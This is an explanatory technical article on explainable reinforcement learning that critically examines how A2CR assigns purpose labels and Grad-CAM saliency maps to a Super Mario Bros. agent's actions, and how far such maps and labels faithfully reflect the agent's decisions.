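# Explaining reinforcement-learning agents' actions through purpose labels and saliency maps, and how far such explanations can be trusted

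## What do a purpose label and a saliency map say about an agent's action?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by reward. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more. Many agents choose their actions with neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read, and explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to work out why such agents act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers from this field and sorts them by whether they explain an agent's whole rule of behaviour, a stretch of its play, or a single action. Purpose labels and saliency maps mostly belong to the last group.

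Suppose that in one frame of the video game Super Mario Bros., Mario stands close to a mushroom, an item worth collecting, and the agent presses jump. A viewer who asks why might get two explanations. One is a saliency map, a heat map laid over the frame that is supposed to mark the parts of the input on which a network's output depends. Here it has a bright patch on the mushroom and little colour elsewhere. The other is a purpose label, a named category for what the action was for, such as "to collect the item". *Advantage Actor-Critic with Reasoner* (A2CR; Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two. In one of its example frames, which is much like this one, the map highlights only the area with the mushroom, and the label is "Breakout", meaning an action with a large gain and a large change on the screen.

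If the map and the label reflect what the agent computed before it pressed jump, together they can show which parts of its input it used and why it jumped.

### How an agent comes to press jump

At each step the agent receives a state, s. In Guo and colleagues' work, the state was a stack of three game frames, each shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. The agent picks an action a, one of 12 button combinations, and the game returns a reward r and a new state s′. The agent picks actions according to its policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of action a in state s. In the mushroom frame, the policy might give jump a probability of 0.7 and spread the other 0.3 over the remaining eleven actions.

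Training aims at the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The Mario experiments use γ = 0.9, so a reward that arrives ten steps later counts for about 35 per cent as much. The value function v(s) is the agent's estimate of the return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is its estimate if it takes action a first. The advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − v(s), is how much better the action is than what the policy does on average in that state.

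After each step the agent can compare its estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error, or TD error:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

Suppose the mushroom frame has a value of 5, the jump earns a reward of 1, and the next frame has a value of 6. Then δ = 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 5 = 1.4, so the step turned out better than the value function predicted.

Actor-critic training uses δ to adjust two networks, which may share their early layers. It adjusts the critic, which outputs v(s), to make δ² smaller. It adjusts the actor, which outputs the policy, to make −log π(a|s) · δ smaller, which raises the probability of an action after a positive δ and lowers it after a negative one. A jump with δ = 1.4 becomes somewhat more likely the next time a similar frame appears.

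This loop contains no purpose. Jumping became likely in such frames because earlier jumps led to positive errors, and the error is a single number that doesn't record whether the gain came from an item, a beaten enemy or progress through the level. During play, the actor alone picks the action. The critic's output shaped the actor only in training, so an explanation of the critic explains an evaluation, not the choice of action. This distinction is less clear in agents without a separate actor. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) point out in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that each output of a value-based agent mixes the value of the situation with the value of one action in it.

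### Three ways to make a saliency map

Every saliency map traces some output of a network back to its input. A survey in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) began with four types in reinforcement learning alone, two of which use objects or attention mechanisms inside the network. Three families of saliency map matter most for purpose labels, and each measures something different.

Gradient maps are the oldest of the three. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with the case where a score is a weighted sum of pixels, so the size of a pixel's weight is its importance. Near any one image, a weighted sum also approximates a deep network's score, and the weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel. The map shows the absolute values of these derivatives, so a bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot.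 A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map, which is usually called Jacobian saliency in reinforcement learning.

In *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015) drew saliency maps for an agent that played the driving game Enduro and had separate outputs for value and advantage. The value map was bright at the horizon, where new cars appear, and at the score display. The advantage map was bright when a car was immediately ahead and faint when the road was clear, because steering hardly matters on an empty road. The same agent can therefore yield two quite different maps for the same frame, so a reader needs to know which output a map belongs to.

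Perturbation maps replace the derivative with an experiment. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, objected that a gradient can point towards changes with no physical meaning, towards frames that the game would never show. They blurred a small region of the frame instead and ran the network again. If I is the frame, I′ the frame with a blur centred on position (i, j), and u the actor's raw outputs, one per action, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities, the brightness of the map at that position is

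S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

In the game Pong, a blur over the ball makes its position uncertain, and S measures how much this changes the actor's outputs. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add new edges and colour. Greydanus and colleagues repeated the blur every five pixels across an 80 × 80 frame, for a total of 256 positions, and made a second map for the critic in the same way. The regions that most affected the actor's outputs generally differed a great deal from those that most affected the critic's.

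The formula has consequences for anyone who reads the map as an explanation of a jump. Squaring removes the sign, so a region whose blurring makes the jump less likely looks the same as one whose blurring makes it more likely. The sum runs over all the actions, so a bright region may have changed the balance between left and right and left the jump alone. And if a blur raises every raw output by the same amount, S is positive although no probability has changed at all, because softmax depends only on differences between outputs. (They used the raw outputs because the maps came out sharper.)

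Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the inside of the network. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, and a cell in a feature map has a high value when some visual pattern is present in the matching part of the image. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, took the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer and an output y, before any softmax. They gave each feature map a weight, the average gradient of y over its Z cells:

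αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

Then they added up the weighted feature maps and kept the positive part:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ), where ReLU(x) is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

As a toy example, suppose two feature maps, A¹ and A², have four cells each, and let y be the raw output for jump. If the gradients of y over the cells of A¹ are 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, their average is α₁ = 0.5. If the gradients over A² are −0.5, 0, −0.3 and −0.2, their average is α₂ = −0.25.

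| Part of the frame | A¹ | A² | 0.5 × A¹ − 0.25 × A² | Grad-CAM value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the mushroom is at the top left, the map will be bright there. The top right held a pattern that counted against jumping, but the map is as dark there as at the bottom right, where there was nothing. Selvaraju and colleagues discard the negative values because they want only the features that support the output. They also offer a variant that reverses the gradient's sign to show the features that count against it. The grid is coarse (14 × 14 cells in the image classifiers they used), so the smooth outline of a patch on a full-size image comes from stretching the grid.

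Unlike the perturbation score, Grad-CAM can explain one specific action. It can also explain outputs that are not actions, because y may be any differentiable output of a suitable network, even one that doesn't choose actions. A2CR produces its purpose maps by applying Grad-CAM to a third network, the Reasoner, which predicts the label from the difference between the frames before and after the action. The actor had no access to the later frame when it chose the action. A bright mushroom on a purpose map is therefore evidence about what the Reasoner's label depends on, and it would take a further argument to show that the mushroom influenced the actor's choice to jump.

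### Four meanings of "purpose"

The label can also be ambiguous, because "purpose" can refer to several things at once. For example, if an enemy is walking towards Mario and the mushroom hangs in the air above it, the agent might jump over the enemy and touch the mushroom on the way. It is then unclear whether the jump was "to collect the item" or to avoid the enemy.

The purpose label is true as a description of the result, since Mario has the mushroom and anyone can check that in the record of the game. A2CR's labels are close to this sense because they derive from the gain and the change on the screen that followed the action. But a result comes after the choice, so it cannot have produced the choice.

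Purpose might instead mean the kind of reward the agent expected. An agent "expects" a reward only in the sense that one of its networks predicts it, and an ordinary critic predicts only the total. Reward decomposition learns a separate value for each named type of reward. If it gave the jump a value of 3 for staying alive and 0.2 for items, then collecting the mushroom was almost irrelevant to the jump, whether or not the agent collected it afterwards.

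A third sense concerns the future states that the agent expected to reach, such as the patch of ground beyond the enemy. Two agents can expect the same reward and differ only in the route they expect to take to it. Neither π(a|s) nor v(s) records that route. A belief map records it as a table of expected future states, which is learned alongside the values.

The last sense of intention is the one an observer ascribes to the agent. Someone who watches the jump may well conclude that Mario went for the mushroom, because a human player probably would have. Guo and colleagues mention earlier work that built explanations on this sense by collecting them from human players, and they object that such annotations are costly and cover a single scenario. The more basic limit is that these explanations depend on how people interpret behaviour, so two agents that behave identically but work differently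 would get the same interpretation.

The label "to collect the item" can therefore describe the result correctly and seem natural to a spectator, yet be wrong about the reward the agent expected and irrelevant to the route it expected. Only predictions of reward or of future states could have existed inside the agent before the button press. Even such a prediction may not have affected the choice, just as the critic's estimate does not affect it during play.

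### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that produced the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. The paper is about software that processes language, but the distinction also applies to agents. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. One example in the first paper is a separate component trained on sample explanations to write a reason for each of a model's decisions. Its reasons may read well, but nothing guarantees that they reflect how the model made its decisions. A2CR's Reasoner is also a separate network trained on labels, although a formula computes those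 labels instead of a human writing them.

People's judgements can provide evidence of plausibility. Selvaraju and colleagues tested how readable saliency maps are by showing 43 crowd workers maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and asking which of the two each map depicted. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time when Grad-CAM sharpened the map and 44 per cent of the time with an older gradient method alone.

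Such testing cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matches the network would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the same warning about tests of whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when it answers correctly and random punctuation when it answers incorrectly. The highlights would help users catch more errors, even though they have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps users reach their goal, as a third quality.

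Showing that a saliency map is faithful requires intervening on the input or the network. If a map is faithful, erasing its brightest regions should change the output and erasing its darkest should not. Huber and colleagues ran this type of test on Atari-playing agents. They also checked whether the maps depend on the agent's learned parameters, since a map that would look the same for an untrained network cannot reflect what the agent learned. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness less directly, by comparing Grad-CAM with maps made by covering patches of the image. Grad-CAM agreed with those maps more than an older gradient method did, but still only weakly. Over 2,510 images, its average rank correlation with them was 0.254, compared with 0.168 for the older method, where 1 would mean the same ordering of regions.

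Erasure also has a weakness, because it assumes that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg list this as a common assumption without endorsing it. If the enemy alone would make the agent jump, and so would the mushroom alone, the agent still jumps when either one is erased. A test that removes one object at a time would therefore count both as irrelevant.

Checking a purpose label requires an intervention that tests its specific claim. For "to collect the item", one could paint sky over the mushroom and run the actor again on the altered frame. If the probability of a jump stays at 0.7, the label does not describe that decision, even if it describes the outcome accurately. If the probability falls to 0.2, the mushroom mattered, but perhaps for another reason. Its pixels may mark a spot in the level where jumping has always earned a reward, or the painted frame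 may be unlike anything the agent met in training. Moving the mushroom, or changing its reward and retraining the agent, would help to separate these possibilities.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to fail some test of this kind, since any explanation simpler than the network leaves something out. They propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks or regions of the input. A label such as "to collect the item" might then be dependable when Mario is alone with a mushroom, but much less so when an enemy is also on screen.

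## How can a program assign a purpose to each action?

A2CR computes its purpose labels with a formula, so it doesn't need explanations collected from people. The formula assigns each action one of four labels based on the action's reward, and on the critic's values and the frames before and after the action. The Reasoner then learns to predict these labels. Training the Reasoner doesn't change the actor or the critic, so Guo and colleagues present it as an add-on for any actor-critic agent.

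### The agent behind the labels

The agent is an advantage actor-critic. In *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) trained agents of this type by running 16 copies at once, each in its own game, so that the training data came from many different situations. They also added an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability more evenly over the available actions and so discourages the agent from settling too early on one action per state.

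Guo and colleagues also run 16 copies, and they train the actor and the critic by minimising

L = L_a + ρ₁L_c − ρ₂H

Here L_a and L_c are the usual actor and critic losses, and H is the policy's entropy. Both weights, ρ₁ and ρ₂, are set to 0.5.

Mnih and colleagues used an entropy weight of only 0.01 for Atari games. To see the difference, take the policy from the mushroom frame, with a probability of 0.7 for jump and the rest spread evenly over the other eleven actions. Its entropy is about 1.33. A policy that gives all twelve actions the same probability has an entropy of about 2.48. At a weight of 0.5, switching to the even policy earns a bonus of 0.58, compared with 0.01 at the lower weight. (How much this matters also depends on the size of the rewards, which differ between the games.)

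Guo and colleagues found that weights between 0.1 and 0.3 helped the agent learn and finish the game, but they chose the high weight because they wanted varied behaviour and more failures to explain. Their agents still learned to finish six of the eight levels.

The discount factor is lower too, at 0.9 instead of the 0.99 that Mnih and colleagues used. As Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, discounting roughly amounts to ignoring effects that arrive much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps after an action. That is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The Mario agent's values, which feed into every label, therefore mostly concern the very near future.

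### Rational and "lazy"

Before they define any labels, Guo and colleagues assume that every action is rational and that the agent is "lazy".

A2CR assumes that the agent is rational, so every action has a purpose to find. Guo and colleagues allow that one might look for a contrary explanation later if an action seems irrational, but the program has no label for a mistake or an accident. Rationality is a strong assumption about an agent that draws its actions at random from a policy. If jump has a probability of 0.7, the agent does something else in three out of ten such frames. The entropy bonus keeps these other actions frequent, and A2CR assigns a purpose to each of them too.

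The laziness assumption is that the agent stays in stable, familiar surroundings unless it has a reason to leave, such as a reward. A large change on the screen therefore needs an explanation. If the agent gained a lot, the gain is the explanation. If it gained little, Guo and colleagues infer that it may have been exploring or preparing for a later benefit. Without this assumption, a large change with little gain might only mean that the agent had wandered off.

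The assumption fits Super Mario Bros. rather badly. According to the game environment's documentation, PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the default reward is the distance Mario moves to the right in a step, minus a penalty when the game clock ticks and minus 15 if he dies. The clock penalty is meant to stop the agent from standing still. Unless Guo and colleagues changed this reward, the agent is rewarded for moving right in almost every frame, so the screen normally changes when it plays well, and no special motive is needed to explain the change.

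Neither assumption enters the calculation of a label. They only justify the names that Guo and colleagues gave to the four possible results.

### From one transition to one label

While the actor and critic train, four more copies of the agent play the game with the current policy. Guo and colleagues call this part of the system the Collector. Its agents supply transitions, which are records (s, a, r, s′) of single steps, but don't update the actor or the critic.

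For each transition, the program computes two numbers. One is the total gain,

G = w₁(v(s′) − v(s)) + (1 − w₁)r

The change in value, v(s′) − v(s), is the "indirect gain", because it reflects how much the agent's situation has improved. The reward is the "direct gain". Guo and colleagues consider the two gains equally important and set w₁ to 0.5.

The other number, the state exploration S_e, measures how much the screen changed. A2CR first estimates how far the picture has shifted from one frame to the next, then compares the parts that overlap. Subtracting the frames without this correction would exaggerate the change whenever the camera moves, because every block and cloud would shift by a few pixels.

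The program uses phase correlation to find the shift between two frames. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves. If the whole picture shifts, each wave keeps its height and only its phase, or position along its cycle, changes. Phase correlation multiplies the transform of one frame by the complex conjugate of the other's and divides the result by its magnitude, so that only the differences in phase remain. Transforming back produces an image with a single bright point, whose position gives the shift (Δx, Δy).

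The mathematics assumes that pixels that leave the frame on one side return on the other. They don't in a real game, so A2CR first fades out the edges of both frames with a filter called a Hamming window. Repeating patterns can also produce several bright points instead of one, which could cause errors in a game whose ground and walls are made of identical blocks.

Guo and colleagues found that Δy is always zero in Super Mario Bros. For frames that are W pixels wide, their formula then reduces to

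S_e = ‖s′[0 : W − Δx] − s[Δx : W]‖ + ‖s[0 : Δx]‖ + ‖s′[W − Δx : W]‖

The square brackets select columns of pixels, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The three terms measure the difference within the area that both frames share, the strip that disappeared on the left, and the strip that appeared on the right.

In an invented example, the frame is 84 × 84 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the screen scrolls by four pixels. Each strip has 336 pixels. If their brightness is 0.5, each strip adds 0.5 × √336, or about 9.2. If Mario and an enemy change 60 pixels of the shared area by 0.4 each, they add only 0.4 × √60, or about 3.1. S_e is about 21 with the scroll and 3 without it, so it mostly measures scrolling.

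How much a scroll adds also depends on the strips' brightness, because the strips count at their full pixel values. If their brightness were 0.1, as in a dark cave, the same scroll would add about 3.7 instead of 18.3, and completely black strips would add nothing.

The program then counts a new transition's G or S_e as large if it is at least the average of that quantity over 500 transitions, drawn at random from a pool of the latest 1,000. The pool covers about 250 steps from each of the four agents if they contribute equally. Guo and colleagues say that they draw a random half to shuffle the order, but order does not affect an average. The draw only adds a little noise to the threshold, typically about 3 per cent of a standard deviation.

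The two comparisons produce four labels:

| G | S_e | Label | Examples from Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above average | At or above average | Breakout | Entering a new level, defeating an opponent |
| At or above average | Below average | Self-improvement | Acquiring gold, equipment or experience |
| Below average | Below average | Hovering | Routine actions, stopping in place |
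| Below average | At or above average | Prospect | Early attacks, dangerous exploration |

Suppose that the critic's value rises from v(s) = 10 to v(s′) = 12 and the reward is 1. Then

G = 0.5 × (12 − 10) + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5

Suppose also that S_e is low. The label is then Self-improvement if the average gain in the pool is 1.2, and Hovering if it is 2.0. Only the agent's recent record differs between the two cases, since the frames, action, reward and values are the same. The program therefore treats the same step as a safe way to get something valuable when recent gains have been low, but as routine when they have been high.

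A relative threshold is useful because the critic's values change as the agent learns and differ between levels, so someone would have to keep adjusting a fixed threshold by hand. But with a relative threshold, some steps in any varied run must reach the average, so even an untrained agent that presses buttons at random would receive some labels for "large" gains.

An average is also sensitive to extreme values. For example, 495 of the 500 sampled steps might be ordinary running with a gain of 1.5, while Mario dies in the other five. If the value falls from 10 to 0 at death and the reward is −15, the gain is −12.5. The five deaths lower the average gain to 1.36, so the program counts every ordinary step as a large gain and labels it Breakout or Self-improvement.

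The formula also doesn't measure everything the label names suggest. Guo and colleagues describe Self-improvement as collecting things such as gold and equipment, but the default reward includes neither coins nor items. A mushroom can raise G only if the critic has learned that frames with a bigger Mario tend to lead to more reward. An action can get the label more simply if it moves Mario right while the screen doesn't scroll, which combines a reward with a small change in the picture.

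### What the gain measures

G looks like a measure of what an action achieved. A line of algebra, which Guo and colleagues don't give, shows that it also contains something else. With w₁ = 0.5, the gain is half of r + v(s′) − v(s), while the TD error is δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s). These sums differ only in the discount on v(s′), so

G = ½[δ + (1 − γ)v(s′)]

In the example transition with γ = 0.9, δ is 1 + 0.9 × 12 − 10 = 1.8 and (1 − γ)v(s′) is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. Half of their sum is 1.5, as before.

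The two parts mean quite different things. Schulman and colleagues prove that if the value function is correct, δ equals, on average, the action's advantage over the policy's usual behaviour, and *Subjective functions* (2025) gives the same identity. The advantage averages to zero over all the actions the policy might pick in a state, because v(s) is the average of Q(s,a) over those actions.

With an accurate critic and γ = 0.9, the average gain in a state is 0.05 times the average value of the next state. It therefore depends on how good the next state is, not on how much more the action achieved than its alternatives would have.

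The quantity (1 − γ)v(s′) is a weighted average of future reward per step. With γ = 0.9, the value v(s′) adds up future rewards with weights 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and multiplying by 0.1 makes these weights sum to 1. G is thus half the sum of an action's advantage and the reward per step that the agent can expect from then on.

Three invented cases, with an accurate critic and a pool average of 1.4, show how this affects the labels:

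| Action | Advantage | v(s′) | G | Compared with the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step on a clear stretch | 0 | 40 | 2.0 | Above average |
| Poor choice on a clear stretch | −1 | 40 | 1.5 | Above average |
| Narrow escape from enemies | 2 | 5 | 1.25 | Below average |

Of the three choices, the escape compares best with its alternatives, yet it can only be labeled Hovering or Prospect. The poor choice will be labeled Breakout or Self-improvement, because Mario made it where almost any action leads to fast progress.

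Breakout is supposed to mean progress, and the first two actions took place during rapid progress, so the label is reasonable as a description of what happened. But explaining why the agent pressed one button instead of another also requires knowing what the other buttons would have done. If every button would have led to the same gain, the gain can't explain the choice.

Raising γ to 0.99 wouldn't solve the problem. With a steady reward of 3 per step, the value is 30 at γ = 0.9 and 300 at γ = 0.99, so (1 − γ)v is 3 in both cases. Changing w₁ doesn't help much either, because in general

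G = w₁δ + w₁(1 − γ)v(s′) + (1 − 2w₁)r

The extra term disappears only if w₁ is zero, and then G is just the reward.

A better solution is to restore the discount, which makes the gain half the TD error. A2CR already computes the TD error to train the actor and critic. Schulman and colleagues show that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the advantage of every action unchanged. This result doesn't apply to the indirect gain, which has the same form but lacks the γ. Even the TD error is a biased estimate of the advantage whenever the critic's values are wrong.

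### What the Reasoner can learn

The formula labels the transitions that the Collector gathers, and the Reasoner is trained on these labels, which Guo and colleagues call "Pseudo-Groundtruth" labels. The Reasoner has the same convolutional structure as the actor-critic, with one more fully connected layer than the actor, and it outputs a score for each of the four labels. Its only input is the pixel-by-pixel difference Δs = s′ − s.

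The subtraction removes everything that stayed the same. Suppose the screen is still and Mario takes a step to the right, once on open ground and once towards an enemy that stays still between the two frames. The two differences may be identical, because only Mario's pixels changed. If they are, the Reasoner has to give both steps the same label. But the critic receives the whole picture and may give the steps very different values, so the formula may label them differently.

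The input doesn't include the action either. If two different buttons lead to the same change on the screen, the Reasoner assigns them the same purpose. The input also includes changes that have nothing to do with the action, such as an enemy walking across the screen, just as it includes Mario's own movement.

The network also doesn't receive the contents of the pool. The transition in the worked example was labeled Self-improvement with one pool and Hovering with another. Its Δs was the same both times, so a network that receives only Δs can't predict both labels correctly. How often such conflicts arise depends on how much the pool's averages change during training.

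These gaps make it important to know how accurate the Reasoner is on transitions it was not trained on, but Guo and colleagues do not report this. The change on the screen should be fairly easy to predict from a frame difference, since a scroll leaves edges all over the picture. The gain is probably harder to predict, because it depends on values and rewards that the Reasoner never receives. To be useful, accuracy would therefore need to be reported separately for the two halves of the label and compared with that of a program that always gives the most common label.

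High accuracy would show only that the Reasoner's labels match the formula's. The formula needs the reward, the critic's values and the pool's averages to label a transition, while the Reasoner needs only the two states. The Reasoner also makes the saliency maps possible, because Grad-CAM requires a network that leads from an image to a label.

Anyone who wants to rebuild the Reasoner also has to fill in some details. With yⱼ equal to 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, pⱼ the network's score for label j, and σ the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, the paper gives the loss as

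L_r = −Σⱼ yⱼ log σ(pⱼ)

Only the correct label contributes to this sum, so a network could make the loss almost zero by giving all four labels very high scores, whatever the input. Guo and colleagues name binary cross-entropy as their loss, which usually has a further term that penalises high scores for wrong labels, and their experiments presumably included it. Their written algorithm also omits Δs from the pool, storing only G, S_e and the label, although the text describes training on the pool's data.

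Early in training, the critic's values are poor, and so are the labels that depend on them. Guo and colleagues suggest an optional delay, starting the Reasoner only after four-fifths of the training is over. Their settings list 20 million training frames for the actor-critic and another 20 million for the Reasoner, which suggests they may not have waited in these experiments.

### What the convergence theorem proves

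Guo and colleagues support the labels with a theorem, which says that the proportions of the labels settle down during training. It treats one feature at a time, either G or S_e. Let X₀ be the feature's value in the "global environment", with distribution function F₀ and mean μ₀, so that F₀(x) is the probability that X₀ is at most x. At each of n updates, the pool contains a sample from a distribution Fᵢ, with mean μᵢ, and the sample's own mean is x̄ᵢ. The label is

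Lᵢ = 1 if X₀ ≥ x̄ᵢ, and 0 otherwise

According to the theorem, if the distributions Fᵢ approach F₀ and the means μᵢ approach μ₀, the proportion of labels equal to 1 approaches F₀(μ₀).

This limit appears to be wrong. A label is 1 when the value is at or above the mean, but F₀(μ₀) is the probability of a value at or below it. For the continuous distributions in the theorem, the limit should be 1 − F₀(μ₀). The error is at the start of the proof, which sets the probability that Lᵢ = 1 to the share of the sample at or below x̄ᵢ. The remaining steps take the limit of this probability.

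For a symmetric distribution the correction makes no difference, because half of the values are above the mean. For a skewed distribution it can matter a lot. In the example with five deaths among 500 steps, 99 per cent of the steps were above the average, and F₀(μ₀) would be 1 per cent if we spread the gains out slightly to make the distribution continuous.

The proof also needs a new, independent draw of X₀ for each label. If a single X₀ were compared repeatedly with averages that approach μ₀, nearly all the labels would eventually be the same, and the proportion of each label would approach 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues clearly intend a new draw each time, since the program continually labels new transitions. They argue that draws are nearly independent if they are far enough apart in training.

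With these repairs, the proportion converges, but the theorem assumes most of the conditions that make it converge. If the distribution of gains converges, the share of gains above the average usually will too. Guo and colleagues expect the distributions to converge because the agents improve and explore more of the map, but a bad policy that had stopped changing would also satisfy the theorem's conditions.

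Convergence also doesn't show that the labels are correct. If someone randomly shuffled all the labels from a training run among its transitions, almost every action might have the wrong label, but the proportions would be the same and would converge to the same limits. The theorem implies that the Reasoner's training data has a stable mix of labels, which is useful for training a classifier, but not that a step labelled Prospect was preparation for anything.

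A corollary extends the result to several features at once. If G and S_e are independent, the proportion of each of the four labels approaches the product of two probabilities. Suppose that 60 per cent of transitions have an above-average gain and 70 per cent an above-average change on the screen:

| Label | Corrected limit | Limit as Guo and colleagues state it |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
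| Self-improvement | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 |
| Hovering | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 |
| Prospect | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 |

The error in the theorem carries over to the stated limits, which swap Breakout with Hovering and Self-improvement with Prospect. This doesn't affect the labels in the experiments, because the program assigns them by comparing values with the average, without using the limits.

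The assumption that G and S_e are independent is harder to defend. Under the default reward, moving right increases r and therefore G, and it also scrolls the screen, which increases S_e. Both features will tend to be high when Mario runs and low when he stops. If so, Breakout and Hovering should be more common than the product formula predicts, even after the correction, and Self-improvement and Prospect should be rarer.

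## What do saliency maps grouped by purpose show?

Grad-CAM can trace any of the Reasoner's four scores back to the Reasoner's input. A2CR takes the highest-scoring label as the action's purpose, and applying Grad-CAM to that label's score gives the main saliency map. Applying it to the other three scores gives a map for each alternative purpose.

Guo and colleagues present the three alternative maps as supporting information and acknowledge that some are unclear, because a frame may contain nothing that suits the purpose. All four maps combine the same feature maps with different weights. If the label is Breakout, the Hovering map marks the parts of the difference image that raise the Hovering score, but it doesn't show which parts of the frame the agent would have used if it had been hovering.

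A map's brightness can also mislead. Rescaling each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1 is standard practice, according to *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020). If A2CR does this, the map for a purpose with almost no support can have a patch as bright as the one in the predicted purpose's map.

### The mushroom, the cloud and the broad maps

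The evidence for these maps is a figure with a few frames from Super Mario Bros. For each frame, it shows a Jacobian map, a perturbation map and the four purpose maps. In the mushroom frame, Guo and colleagues find the Jacobian map impossible to interpret. They consider the perturbation map better, but it highlights a cloud, which they call counterintuitive. The Breakout map highlights only the mushroom. In two other examples, the Hovering maps are much broader, which they say suits that kind of action.

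They conclude that maps tied to a purpose are more focused and easier to understand. They report no measure of faithfulness, no user study and no randomisation test of whether the maps depend on what the network learned.

The purpose maps also differ from the older methods in method, network and input all at once, because the older methods are normally applied to the agent's own networks and a frame from the game. Applying Grad-CAM to the actor on the same frames could show where the extra focus comes from.

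*Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata, 2019) had already applied Grad-CAM to an actor, using its raw score for the chosen action. In BeamRider, one of the games tested, the player has three torpedoes and fires them by pressing up. In frames where the agent still had its torpedoes, the maps were bright over the torpedo display in the corner of the screen. The agent chose some version of "up" in 219 of 300 such frames, but the display was bright even when it chose something else. These maps are also hand-picked examples without a test of faithfulness, but they at least come from the network that chose the action.

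The cloud may not be a flaw in the perturbation map either. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that were rewarded for horizontal progress in Sonic the Hedgehog, another side-scrolling game. Perturbation maps highlighted the timer, the clouds and background textures. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still reached the reward at which training stopped. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The agents had therefore relied on the scoreboard in a way that helped them in the training levels but hurt them elsewhere.

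Song and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the clouds, which track Sonic's progress by moving backwards on the screen as he runs forwards. These experiments concerned the scoreboard, so the clouds' role is an inference. But Mario's environment also rewards horizontal progress, and an actor that receives three successive frames could use a cloud to work out how fast the screen is moving. If it does, a map that highlights the cloud is more faithful than one that doesn't, even if it looks odd.

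### Why a focused map can be wrong

People tend to prefer a map that covers a recognisable object. Draelos and Carin warn against treating such coverage as a sign of correctness, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a faithful map would then highlight the tracks. They compared Grad-CAM with their own variant, HiResCAM, on networks for which HiResCAM provably shows the locations that raised the score. Crowd workers judged the two methods' maps for 250 image-object pairs. For 18 of the 20 kinds of object, they more often rated the Grad-CAM map as more focused on the object, although HiResCAM was the one that matched the network's calculation.

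Grad-CAM can highlight places that do not affect the score, because it averages the gradients over a whole feature map. Suppose a feature map has four cells, with a value of 4 at the mushroom, 4 at a cloud, and 0 in the other two. The gradient is 0.8 at the mushroom and 0 everywhere else, so a small change at the cloud would not affect the score. The average gradient is 0.2, and Grad-CAM gives both the mushroom and the cloud a brightness of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives 3.2 for the mushroom and 0 for the cloud.

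In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed that this also happens in a trained network. They built an image classifier and permanently set some of its weights to zero, so that the bottom 24 per cent of each image could not affect the output. The classifier still placed the correct answer among its top five guesses 87 per cent of the time. Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the bottom region even though the classifier could not use it.

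Their classifier and the Reasoner both end in three fully connected layers, but HiResCAM's guarantee covers only networks with one. Draelos and Carin knew of no gradient-based method with a guarantee for every kind of network. Replacing Grad-CAM with HiResCAM might improve A2CR's maps, but it wouldn't guarantee that they are correct.

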